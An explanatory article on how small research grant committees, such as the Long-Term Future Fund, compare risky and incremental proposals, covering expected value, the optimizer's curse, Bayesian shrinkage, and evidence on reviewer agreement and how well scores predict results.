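# Funding high-risk or incremental research: how small grant committees weigh chance of success against payoff

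## What a small grant committee has to decide

A small grant committee, usually fewer than a dozen people, divides a fixed sum of money among research proposals. Foundations, charities and companies all use such committees. Applicants nearly always ask for more than the committee has, so its members spend much of their time rejecting proposals. The hardest choices are between a proposal that extends a known method and will probably deliver a modest result, and one that will probably fail but would change its field if it worked.

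Government science agencies face the same choice with far more people. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) report in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, receives about 80,000 applications a year, which more than 2,000 reviewers assess in over 150 standing panels. The European Research Council runs 25 panels of about 15 members each. Agencies this large can send a proposal to people who know its subject, whereas the same few members of a small committee judge every proposal.

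### Who sits on one

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is among the best-documented examples. From 2017 until August 2026 it funded work on threats to humanity's long-run prospects, and in later years it focused mostly on risks from advanced artificial intelligence. EA Funds, the charitable program that housed it, reports that it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

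Most of the people who made those grants had other jobs. In September 2023, when fund manager Linchuan Zhang introduced the team for a public question session, the chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, and Oliver Habryka ran the organization behind the web forum LessWrong. Habryka estimated during the session that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, 2023) reported 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. At 2,000 working hours a year per full-time job, the staff had about three hours for each application, including meetings and paperwork.

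The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains why the fund relied on people who spent most of the week doing research or running organizations. Full-time grantmakers, it argues, have little contact with the work itself and rarely build a deep understanding of any one area. Relying on part-time managers slowed decisions, and Zhang put the typical wait for an answer at about a month and the average at about two. When the managers stepped back in 2026, they kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money and gave about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds has given that fund a full-time head, partly in the hope of quicker and more reliable answers.

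In 2017, one of the world's largest drug companies began running a yearly contest for ideas too unusual for its normal research budget. *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (Krieger and Nanda, 2021) examines how evaluators treated ambitious ideas in the third round. The company's scientists cut 165 applications to twelve. In August 2020, a panel of eight company leaders and one outside academic watched the twelve teams present and chose four. The winning teams received an average of about $2 million each and 18 months away from their usual duties.

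### What members read, and how much they refuse

According to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) application took less than an hour, and applicants could ask for anything from $1,000 to $500,000. The fund invited organizations and individuals to its 2025 round, including independent researchers and people who wanted to change careers. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in a reply to Eevee (2024), *Any tips on applying for EA funding?*, that a good application gives a concrete plan, even a basic one, describes tests the applicant has already run, and explains why a grant would serve better than a job or an internship.

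The resulting grants varied widely in size and purpose. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe grants of $1,500 for a newcomer to technical AI safety to rent computer chips, $40,000 for six months of another researcher's pay, and $121,575 for a year of work by Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk to the public.

At the drug company, between four and seven colleagues read each full proposal and scored it from 1 to 5 on transformational potential, breadth of application, time to a first prototype, feasibility and the quality of the team. The organizers told them that transformational potential would count triple and that feasibility and team quality would count double. Finalists then had ten minutes to present and up to ten more to answer the panel's questions.

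Both committees rejected most applications. The drug company funded four of its 165 applications, about 2.4%, though a team that reached the final had a one in three chance. The LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications in the eleven months to March 2024, or 19.3%. Its managers desk-rejected 153 of the others, refusing them without a full evaluation.

The LTFF's acceptance rate had recently been much higher. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that the fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Money for this kind of work grew scarce at the end of 2022, and the managers raised their funding bar, the lowest rating at which they would fund a proposal. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on when they applied, and the rate could have fallen without proposals getting worse.

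### Incremental and ambitious research

An incremental project extends known methods, is likely to succeed and has a modest payoff. An ambitious project will probably fail but would change a field if it worked. Ambitious projects are also called "high-risk, high-gain" or "transformative" research, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) did much to popularize the word "transformative".

In September 2004 the NSF's governing body, the National Science Board, held a workshop on what it then called high-risk research. By December it had appointed a Task Force on Transformative Research. NSF programs were already using "transformative" loosely to mean "bold" or "innovative". The National Science Board's *Enhancing Support of Transformative Research at the National Science Foundation* (2007) defined transformative research as research whose ideas could radically change how scientists understand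 an important existing concept, or could create a new paradigm or field. The NSF adopted a slightly broader version that also covers tools and educational practice. The change of name from "high-risk" to "transformative" shifted the emphasis from the chance of success to the potential payoff.

The Board worried that the NSF was missing such work. It argued that transformative proposals do badly when experts with a heavy stake in current theory dominate the review, and when tight budgets make funders avoid risk. It also found that scientists were keeping their most radical ideas to themselves. They had some reason to, since the NSF turned down highly rated proposals worth more than $2 billion in fiscal year 2004. The Board based these conclusions on workshops and a review of the NSF's programs. Most studies that measure what panels choose are more recent.

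The Board considered incremental and transformative research equally valuable and credited incremental work with the vast majority of scientific understanding. It also acknowledged that people usually recognize transformative research only long afterward, so a committee has to guess which proposals might lead to it. A low chance of success is a poor guide, since a project with a 5% chance of a modest result is a bad project. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that many proposals are risky or novel without any serious prospect of a breakthrough.

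### Expected value, variance and hits

Committees that want to compare a likely small gain with an unlikely large one usually use expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and Karnofsky rated them equally promising. The second grant, however, has high variance, a measure of how widely possible outcomes are spread around the expected value, while the first has none.

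Karnofsky's essay popularized the term hits-based giving among private donors. The term means accepting that most grants will fail, because a few hits should produce results worth many times their cost and supply most of the value. Karnofsky was willing to back work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. EA Funds likewise expects most grants from its new fund to return little or nothing.

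In an invented example, a fund has $1 million for ten grants of $100,000. That size is realistic, since the LTFF paid a small nonprofit $99,330 to spend a year building and maintaining websites and other infrastructure for AI safety. One unit of value is worth $100,000, the size of one grant. A safe, incremental proposal has an 80% chance of producing 2 units, and an ambitious one has a 5% chance of producing 60. Either produces nothing if it fails.

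| Proposal | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 2 units | 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 units | 0.8 units |
| Ambitious | 5% | 60 units | 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 units | 13.1 units |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it measures spread in the same units as the value. The ambitious proposal has nearly twice the expected value of the safe one. Ten grants like it would produce 30 units on average, against 16 from ten safe ones.

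That advantage depends on a chance of success that is small and uncertain. If the ambitious proposal's true chance is *p*, its expected value is 60 × *p*. This equals the safe proposal's 1.6 when *p* is 1.6 ÷ 60, or about 2.7%. Below that, the safe proposal has the higher expected value. The committee could also be wrong about the payoff. At a 5% chance of success, the two proposals would have equal expected value if the payoff were 32 units instead of 60.

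Misjudging the chance of success matters much less for the safe proposal than for the ambitious one. If the safe proposal's true chance is 70% instead of 80%, its expected value drops by only 0.2 units. If the ambitious proposal's is 2.5% instead of 5%, its expected value drops by 1.5 units. To tell 2.5% from 5%, committee members have to judge whether one such project in forty would succeed or one in twenty, and few of them have followed forty comparable projects to the end.

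### Three meanings of "risk"

When a committee member calls a proposal too risky, they may mean that it is likely to fail, that its chance of success is hard to estimate, or that it could cause harm. Members who do not say which they mean can spend a long time arguing about different things.

"Risk" most often means the chance that a project yields nothing, which is 95% for the ambitious proposal and 20% for the safe one. The ambitious proposal's expected value of 3.0 units already accounts for its nineteen failures in twenty. A member who accepts that estimate and then marks the proposal down because it will probably fail is counting the same failures twice. There can still be reasons to dislike a wide spread of outcomes, but members should argue for them separately.

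A member may instead doubt the 5% itself. Doubt alone does not lower the expected value. If the committee thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5% and the proposal is still worth 3.0 units. The estimate becomes a problem when its errors tend to go in one direction. In *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of Karnofsky's essay under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It treats this as a practical reason to favor lower-risk grants, even when a riskier one has the higher expected value on paper. In the example, an estimate of twice the true chance is enough to reverse the choice.

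Small committees are especially open to this kind of doubt because they often judge work outside their own fields. Zhang, the main evaluator of a $17,000 LTFF grant for research on the security of new biotechnology, consulted an academic in the field and then a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both were positive, and Zhang approved the grant but admitted deferring to them more than was comfortable.

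A committee has to consider harm separately, since a project can do exactly what it promised and leave the world worse off. The LTFF paid $40,000 to help Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid turn their research on steering language models into academic papers. The managers saw that better steering could also make AI more commercially useful and so speed up the development of more capable systems. Zhang guessed that they had made the right call, but Zhang and colleagues say the fund was still learning to make such decisions.

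In an expected-value calculation, harm is an outcome with a negative value. Suppose the ambitious proposal keeps its 5% chance of producing 60 units of good but also has a 2.5% chance of doing 60 units of damage. Its expected value falls from 3.0 to 1.5, just below the safe proposal's 1.6.

Venture capital, the usual model for hits-based giving, offers little guidance on harm. As the online discussion *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* notes, a limited liability company will generally not be worth less than nothing to its shareholders, however much damage it does to others. To a funder that cares about the damage, a grant can be worth less than nothing. Coefficient Giving therefore considers a grant's worst plausible case alongside its best, and looks for projects whose worst case it can accept. The drug company's five scores did not cover harm, but a new drug must still pass years of safety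 testing before it reaches patients, while a published method for steering language models faces no comparable test.

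## Putting numbers on the chance of success and the payoff

The ambitious proposal in the example had a 5% chance of success and a payoff of 60 units. Real proposals don't include these figures, so to compare expected values, a committee has to estimate both. It also has to account for each grant's cost and what would have happened without the grant.

### The steps of an estimate

Members start by saying what would count as success. Nobody can put a probability on "a better understanding of language models", because nobody could check afterward whether it had happened. Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan, economists who study science funding, built a review method around this step. As the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, describes it, each reviewer names the main outcome a proposal could lead to and, if useful, a second one, then gives each a probability between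 0 and 1 and a value on a scale such as 0 to 100. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its value and adding the results gives a total, which the funder uses to rank proposals. FAS's *Predicting Progress* describes a fall 2023 pilot of this approach, run with the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which a small group of experts reviewed five life science proposals.

FAS likes the method because it limits how much a reviewer's preference for feasible projects can affect the final ranking. The 0 to 100 scale works less well for breakthroughs, because a reviewer who gives a modest but useful result 1 point can give a breakthrough at most 100, even if the breakthrough is worth a thousand times as much.

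The best starting point for the probability is a base rate, which is how often similar projects have succeeded. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the example of a 50% chance that a Phase 1 drug trial leads to a Phase 2 trial. Staff then raise or lower that figure for the particular grant. Committees that fund new kinds of research rarely have such a record. They can instead split a project into steps, estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones worked, and multiply. Four steps at 50% each give a chance of about 6%. Slightly optimistic estimates of 60% per step give 13%, about twice as high.

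Committee members need a common unit to value success. Coefficient Giving, which makes grants in both health and economic development, uses the benefit of giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. It values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 of these units. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, most studies of what people would give up for another healthy year support values from 25,000 to 500,000. The value chosen makes no difference when a committee compares two projects that both save lives, but it can decide a comparison between a vaccine and a job program. A committee that funds only one kind of work can use any unit, as long as all members use the same one.

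The next step is to subtract what would have happened without the grant, which grantmakers call the counterfactual. If another funder would have paid for the project, the grant adds little. Somebody would probably have made most scientific discoveries eventually, so Hickman credits a grant only with the years by which it brings a discovery forward. The default is five years, with fewer in a crowded field and more in a neglected one. When several funders share the cost, each takes credit in proportion to what it paid, or judges its share where the amounts are unclear.

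Dividing by cost then gives the value of each dollar:

**value per dollar = probability × value × share due to the grant ÷ cost**

Suppose there is a one in four chance that someone else would fund the ambitious proposal, so 75% of its value is due to the grant. At a cost of $100,000, or one unit, its value per dollar is 0.05 × 60 × 0.75 ÷ 1 = 2.25. If the safe proposal has an even chance of being funded elsewhere, its value per dollar is 0.80 × 2 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.8. The values in the earlier table, 3.0 and 1.6, are for the case where nobody else would fund either proposal.

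If another funder would have paid for the safe proposal, the committee's grant frees that funder's money for something else, and a complete estimate would include the value of that other use. The same issue arises for anyone who tries to steer other people's giving. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less*, abrahamrowe (2025) argues that for such people, what the money would otherwise have done can matter more than how good the chosen project is.

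### How Coefficient Giving makes its estimates

Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable: the problem is large, other funders have not already covered it, and more money could make progress. These criteria roughly correspond to the value, the share due to the grant and the probability in the formula. For individual grants in global health, staff usually then write out a calculation. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) includes one for a trial of adding atorvastatin, a cheap and widely available statin, to standard tuberculosis treatment.

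| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Patients who could benefit each year | 5.5 million |
| Patients who would take the drug | 60%, or 3.3 million |
| Deaths prevented each year | 0.6% of those patients, or about 19,900 |
| Value of one year of benefit | about 540,000 healthy years, or 54 billion units |
| Years by which the grant brings the benefit forward | 1 |
| Chance that the later trials succeed | 40% |
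| Cost of all the research and rollout | $7 million |
| Value per dollar | 54 billion × 1 × 40% ÷ 7 million = about 3,000 |

The grant itself was only $320,000, and dividing by that figure would have given a value of about 67,500 per dollar. The staff divided by the full $7 million because the trial achieves nothing unless someone also pays for the later trials and the rollout. Small committees often face this problem, since a six-month research grant usually pays for only the first stage of what the applicant describes.

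More than a year later, the staff revised their figures. They thought 30% would have been a better estimate of the chance of success than 40%, and that the grant brought the drug forward by about three years instead of one. Together, these two changes multiply the estimated value by 2.25. The staff also thought widespread adoption might take 18 years instead of eight, which lowers the value because fewer people would have tuberculosis by then. Overall, the value still rose. The largest correction was to the counterfactual, meaning how much later the drug would have arrived without the grant.

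Another calculation, for a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint, is closer to what a committee would do for a research grant with a long chain of steps. The staff gave the project a 50% chance of producing a reference method for testing paint. They assumed that countries with 20% of the lead exposure in poorer countries would adopt the method, that paint causes 5% of that exposure, and that adoption would remove 32% of the paint problem. Multiplying these figures gives an expected reduction of 0.16% in all lead exposure in poorer countries. The staff then gave the scanner's developers 10% of the credit, assumed that the grant sped up the work by eight years, and attributed 80% of the developers' share to Coefficient Giving. The result was about 6,500 units per dollar.

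The staff also estimated a range for most of these guesses. The grant stayed above the funder's minimum of 2,000 when any one guess was moved to the pessimistic end of its range. But the result would fall to about 1,600 if only 10% of the exposure were in countries that adopt the method and the developers deserved 5% of the credit, both within the staff's ranges. Testing one guess at a time therefore understates the uncertainty in a long chain of guesses.

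When staff cannot assign a probability to every outcome, they use the best and worst plausible cases. In the 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky judged a project's importance by the good it would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and used the damage it could do to judge how much checking it needed. This is quick, but a best case doesn't show how likely it is. Two proposals can have the same best case even though one is ten times as likely to achieve it.

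Staff also record forecasts and later check them against what happened. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, describes an optional section of the internal grant write-up where investigators enter a percentage, an outcome and a date, and later mark the outcome true or false. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the United Kingdom by January 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant. Forecasts like these cover the early steps of a project, and all of them can come true without the project producing the large payoff that justified the grant. Staff have been slightly too optimistic even on these questions.

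Coefficient Giving warns that its calculations can undervalue benefits that are hard to measure, including those of basic research, and it may skip the calculations for very small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had about three hours for each application, so they could not have built a model like the one for tuberculosis for every one.

### What a single score leaves out

Many funders ask reviewers for a single score instead. Government agencies often use a scale such as 1 to 9, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers voted on a scale from −5 to +5. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) observes that scoring a proposal partly means estimating how likely it is to succeed and how much success would be worth. A reviewer who gives one score does not have to state either estimate. The Good Science Project, which works on reforming research funding, has proposed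 that agencies try asking reviewers for percentages.

Combining the two estimates into a single score can hide why members disagree. Suppose one member rates a proposal low because it will probably fail, and another rates it equally low because its results would not matter even if it worked. A larger payoff might change the first member's mind, while no evidence that the project is feasible might persuade the second. If each had written down both estimates, they would know what to discuss. A single score also has no fixed relation to value, so a 4 does not mean twice the value of a 2, and a nine-point scale cannot show that one project is worth a hundred times another.

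Scoring several qualities separately solves only part of this problem. The drug company's evaluators gave separate marks for feasibility and transformational potential, but the company combined them in weighted totals, where a high mark for potential can make up for a low mark for feasibility. An expected-value calculation instead multiplies the chance of success by the payoff, so a project with no chance of success is worth nothing whatever its potential.

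A committee member can give a single score in a few seconds, and can factor in an applicant's track record or a vague worry without fitting it into a formula. For small grants that may be a reasonable trade-off. A committee could keep the score and also ask for a rough probability, which would take each member perhaps another minute.

### Why the winner is probably overrated

Even if a committee's estimates are unbiased, it will tend to overrate the proposals it chooses, because a proposal is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and calculated its size in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

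In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero. The estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, expect a value of 0.85 and get zero. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten equal options and 2.5 for a hundred, so a committee that chooses a few proposals from a large pool should expect more disappointment than one that chooses from a handful.

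The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. In their 2007 correction to the paper, which fixed an error in their simulation, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.54 (originally 0.22) when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 73% to 98% over the same range.

Ambitious proposals usually have rougher estimates than safe ones, so they are more likely to rank at the top by mistake. If every estimate were equally rough, the curse would inflate the winners' estimated values but not change the ranking.

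### Correcting the estimates

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate toward what the committee would have expected of a typical proposal, and to pull rough estimates further. The expectation before reading a proposal is the prior. When both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the correction is:

**corrected value = prior mean + [prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)**

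The prior mean is the average value of proposals like this one, and the prior variance measures how much their true values differ. The noise variance measures how far the committee's estimates tend to be from the true values. Suppose the prior mean is 1 unit and the prior variance is 1. The committee estimates that a safe proposal, slightly better than the one in the first table, is worth 2 units, and this estimate has a noise variance of 0.25. Its estimate for the ambitious proposal is 3 units, with a noise variance of 4.

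| Proposal | Estimate | Noise variance | Weight on the estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 0.25 | 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |
| Ambitious | 3 | 4 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 |

The safe proposal now ranks first. With a noise variance of 4, the ambitious proposal would need an estimate of 5 to match it. The committee could improve the estimates by having four members value each proposal independently, which would cut the noise variances to a quarter. If the averages were still 2 and 3, the corrected values would be about 1.94 for the safe proposal and 2.0 for the ambitious one, which would rank first again. This works only if the members' errors are independent. If all four have read the same enthusiastic reference, their average is closer in reliability to one estimate than to four independent ones.

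The ambitious proposal loses value in this calculation because the committee is unsure of the 5% and the 60, and the noise variance represents that uncertainty. The spread of the project's possible outcomes does not lower its value. A committee that chose 5% after considering how similar projects usually turn out has already made this correction informally and should not make it again.

Choosing the prior is the hard part. A committee could use the average of its past grants, of all the applications it receives, or of research in the field, and these might give quite different answers. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the correction can fail when the prior is wrong, and describes a fallback from Smith and Winkler that moves each estimate partway toward the average of all the estimates. A committee with eighty applications could do the same with its own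 estimates.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a broader argument five years before the essay on hits-based giving. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky objected to donors who multiplied a few rough guesses and gave to whichever charity came out highest. Someone who reasons this way might let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit, because of a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research could save two lives. Karnofsky thought such donors also had no reason to check their most exciting claims and didn't reward charities for being open about their results.

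The essay's simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would pick the older one. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, corrected for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer. Under that formula the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

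Karnofsky applied the normal prior to charities, using mathematics by Dario Amodei. The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a very rough estimate of X has an error as large as X. The corrected value is then X ÷ (X² + 1), so an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 100 becomes about 0.01. Above 1, a larger estimate makes the project look worse. Karnofsky concluded that the common, seemingly cautious practice of cutting a rough estimate to 10% or 1% of its size can be far too generous.

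This result depends on two assumptions, and commenters on Karnofsky's essays challenged both. The first is that the error grows as fast as the estimate. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, doubted that it grows quite that fast. Ron Noble pointed out that if it does, then the better a charity looks, the higher the chance that it is terrible, which seems odd.

The other assumption is that the prior follows a bell curve. Replying to *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky's November 2011 follow-up for GiveWell, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a normal prior puts the odds of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the mean at one in hundreds of billions. No evidence could then convince a donor that smallpox vaccination or the Green Revolution had done far more good than usual, because a hoax would always be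 more likely. The worked example above has the same weakness. Its prior, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, practically rules out any proposal worth 8 units, but a fund looking for hits presumably believes that a few exist.

Ord and Shulman preferred priors with heavier tails, which give extreme values more probability and so shrink large estimates less. Under the normal prior in the example, an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 100 falls to about 1.01. If the committee instead thinks in multiples, so that a project worth 10 is as far from average as one worth a tenth, and gives the prior and the estimate equal weight, an estimate of 100 becomes about 10 and one of 10,000 becomes about 100. These cuts are still severe, but larger estimates continue to count for more.

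Karnofsky accepted that the normal prior was a simplification but answered that the conclusion would survive most reasonable alternatives. On this view, the weight that a rough claim of enormous impact deserves depends on whether large impacts become rare faster than they become valuable. The claim deserves little weight if projects with ten times the impact are a hundred times rarer, but a lot if they are only five times rarer. Nobody in the exchange had data that could settle this for research grants. Shulman's examples are also successes recognized in hindsight, while a committee needs to know how much proposals differ in expected value when it reads them. Those differences are probably much smaller, since most of the proposals that could have led to a great discovery did not.

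Ord also objected that Karnofsky had confused the aim of maximizing expected value with the difficulty of calculating it. Ord argued that the aim is still right as long as donors calculate correctly. Karnofsky mostly agreed about the aim but doubted that anyone could do the calculation formally, and recommended checking a charity from many independent angles instead. In the model, four independent estimates that agree can support a corrected value of up to 1, twice the limit for a single estimate. GiveWell still treats cost-effectiveness as its most important single input but does not choose programs on that basis alone (GiveWell 2017).

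Karnofsky argued in a 2016 essay that funders should not require strong evidence, because that would rule out most potential hits. Instead, they should know a field deeply or rely on someone who does. In terms of the correction, this expertise is another way to reduce the noise, but it is harder for a small committee whose few members cover many subjects.

The optimizer's curse may also help explain why Coefficient Giving suspects that its own estimates run too high. Even if its staff had no bias, the curse would make the estimates for the grants it funds too high on average. The funder's *Cost-Effectiveness* page gives a near-certain return of 3,000 units per dollar and a 10% chance of 30,000 as examples of grants that would clear its minimum of about 2,000. If the true chance in the second case were 6%, the expected return would be 1,800, and the grant would fall short.

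## How well committees predict which proposals succeed

The ambitious proposal in the running example is the better choice only if its true chance of success is above about 2.7%. A committee that funds it at an estimated 5% is relying on its ability to predict success. Researchers have tested that ability mostly at large science agencies, which keep reviewers' scores and can trace the papers that came out of each grant. The simplest test is whether reviewers of the same proposal agree, because if they don't, some of them must be wrong.

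### Agreement between reviewers

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and studied 43 reviewers' ratings of a shared set of 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on quality in either their scores or their written critiques. According to UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer consistently turned weaknesses into a score, but two reviewers who found the same number of weaknesses could give quite different scores.

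In Carnes and Pier's *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), discussing proposals made reviewers agree more with their own panel but not with other panels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05. When members of a small committee agree at the end of a meeting, that is therefore not much evidence that they are right.

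However, the NIH had already funded all 25 applications in this experiment. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that this kind of selection can lower reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. If every proposal is good, there is little real difference to detect, and reliability falls toward zero however careful the reviewers are. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three reviewers' scores. When the researchers kept only the best two-thirds of the applications, reliability dropped to zero.

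Reviewers can therefore tell strong proposals from weak ones, but their scores hardly separate the strong ones from each other. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found the same pattern by applying a hypothetical funding cutoff. Pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of the cutoff an application fell for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. This is a problem for a committee that can fund one application in five, because most of its difficult decisions are among the strong applications. Erosheva and colleagues suspect that reviewers would do better if funders asked them to compare the finalists directly instead of rating every proposal against the whole range.

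A committee can also improve reliability by adding members. If one member's score has reliability *r*, the average of *n* independent scores has reliability:

**reliability of the average = n × r ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]**

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, used a collection of 134,991 reviews to estimate *r*, the reliability of a single reviewer's score, for four Norwegian funders. The estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. With *r* at 0.25, the average score of four members who score independently has a reliability of 0.57. It would take nine members to reach 0.75, the level researchers usually call good. To reach that level, the four funders would need between eight and 14 reviewers per application.

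One of the four, the Kavli Trust, had only twelve reviewers for 297 applications, which makes it the closest to a small committee. On a scale from 1 to 7, its reviewers' scores differed from the average for the same application by a full point, compared with 0.54 to 0.66 points at the other funders. Its single-review reliability was still 0.26, because its scores also varied more from one application to the next. Foundation Dam had the least disagreement of the four but the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave most applications similar scores, which made it hard to tell which were best. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement for a European Union research program, but the proposals were generally strong, so similar scores across proposals may be part of the reason.

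Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' stable tendencies to score harshly or generously, which committees often blame for disagreement, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Adjusting every reviewer's scores for these tendencies would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Outside experts disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, while reviewers with a duty to read in depth disagreed slightly less. This suggests that a small committee would improve consistency more by adding another independent reader than by finding a better-qualified one.

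### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, so a stronger test compares their scores with what the grants produced. Danielle Li and Leila Agha did this in 2015 for more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 through 2008. They compared each grant's percentile score, which ranks it against other applications to the same panel (0 is best), with the number of papers that acknowledged the grant within five years and how often other scientists cited those papers.

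A panel score about ten points worse predicted 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even among grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year and whose applicants had similar records. The link was stronger for the most successful work, where the same difference in score predicted 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. The scores therefore held information about a grant's prospects that the applicant's résumé did not.

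Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and came to a much gloomier conclusion. Many of the original grants had scores too poor to win funding today, so they kept only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better. Within that group:

- Scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations.
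- Only grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than those below them.
- Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations at all.

Fang and colleagues also asked how often scores would put a pair of grants in the right order. When one grant was drawn from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

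Both analyses can be right because one describes averages and the other individual grants. In the reanalysis, each extra percentile point went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point gap corresponded to about 96. Individual grants, however, varied around the predicted number with a standard deviation of about 605. A difference of 96 is therefore easy to detect across 100,000 grants but of little use for choosing between two. If one committee funded ten grants and another funded ten that scored ten points worse, the second committee's grants would still receive more citations in total about 36% of the time, assuming the variation followed a bell curve.

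The NIH makes so many grants that a small advantage on each adds up to a great deal of research. A small committee whose scores were equally good would gain as much per grant, but its results would vary too much for it to detect the gain. Proposals are therefore still worth reading, but the weak link between scores and results is a reason to spend less time deciding between two strong ones, especially for a committee with only a few hours for each application.

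Neither analysis covers the proposals that the NIH rejected. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the agency was systematically turning away the most promising work, because better scores predicted more highly cited papers among the grants it did fund. That is an extrapolation, and among the roughly 1% of funded grants with scores worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations. Agency staff had usually overruled the ranking to fund these grants, so they seem to have spotted some good projects that the panels had missed.

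### The records of small funders

Small funders rarely have thousands of grants to analyze, but they can check their own forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the outcomes given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff, whose forecasts the previous section described, have been slightly too optimistic. But good calibration isn't enough to choose between proposals. A committee that gave every ambitious proposal a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated if one in twenty succeeded, but its forecasts wouldn't help it decide which to fund.

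Another way to check is to follow up on every grant. The blogger Scott Alexander did this for ACX Grants, a program that has funded science, charities, lobbying and startups. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 grants from two rounds, which cost about $3 million. Alexander gives no tally, so the table below sorts the entries by their descriptions. "Delivered" means that the grantee finished the main thing it was funded to do, or was running the organization it helped to start.

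| Outcome | First round, three years on | Second round, one year on | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Still under way | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Failed, fell short or dropped the original plan | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Unknown or private | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | 73 |

Perhaps ten of these could go in a different row of the table. One grant backed a Seattle ballot measure for approval voting, but the city council put a rival reform on the ballot, and the rival won. The table lists the project as a failure, although Seattle will get a new voting system partly because of it.

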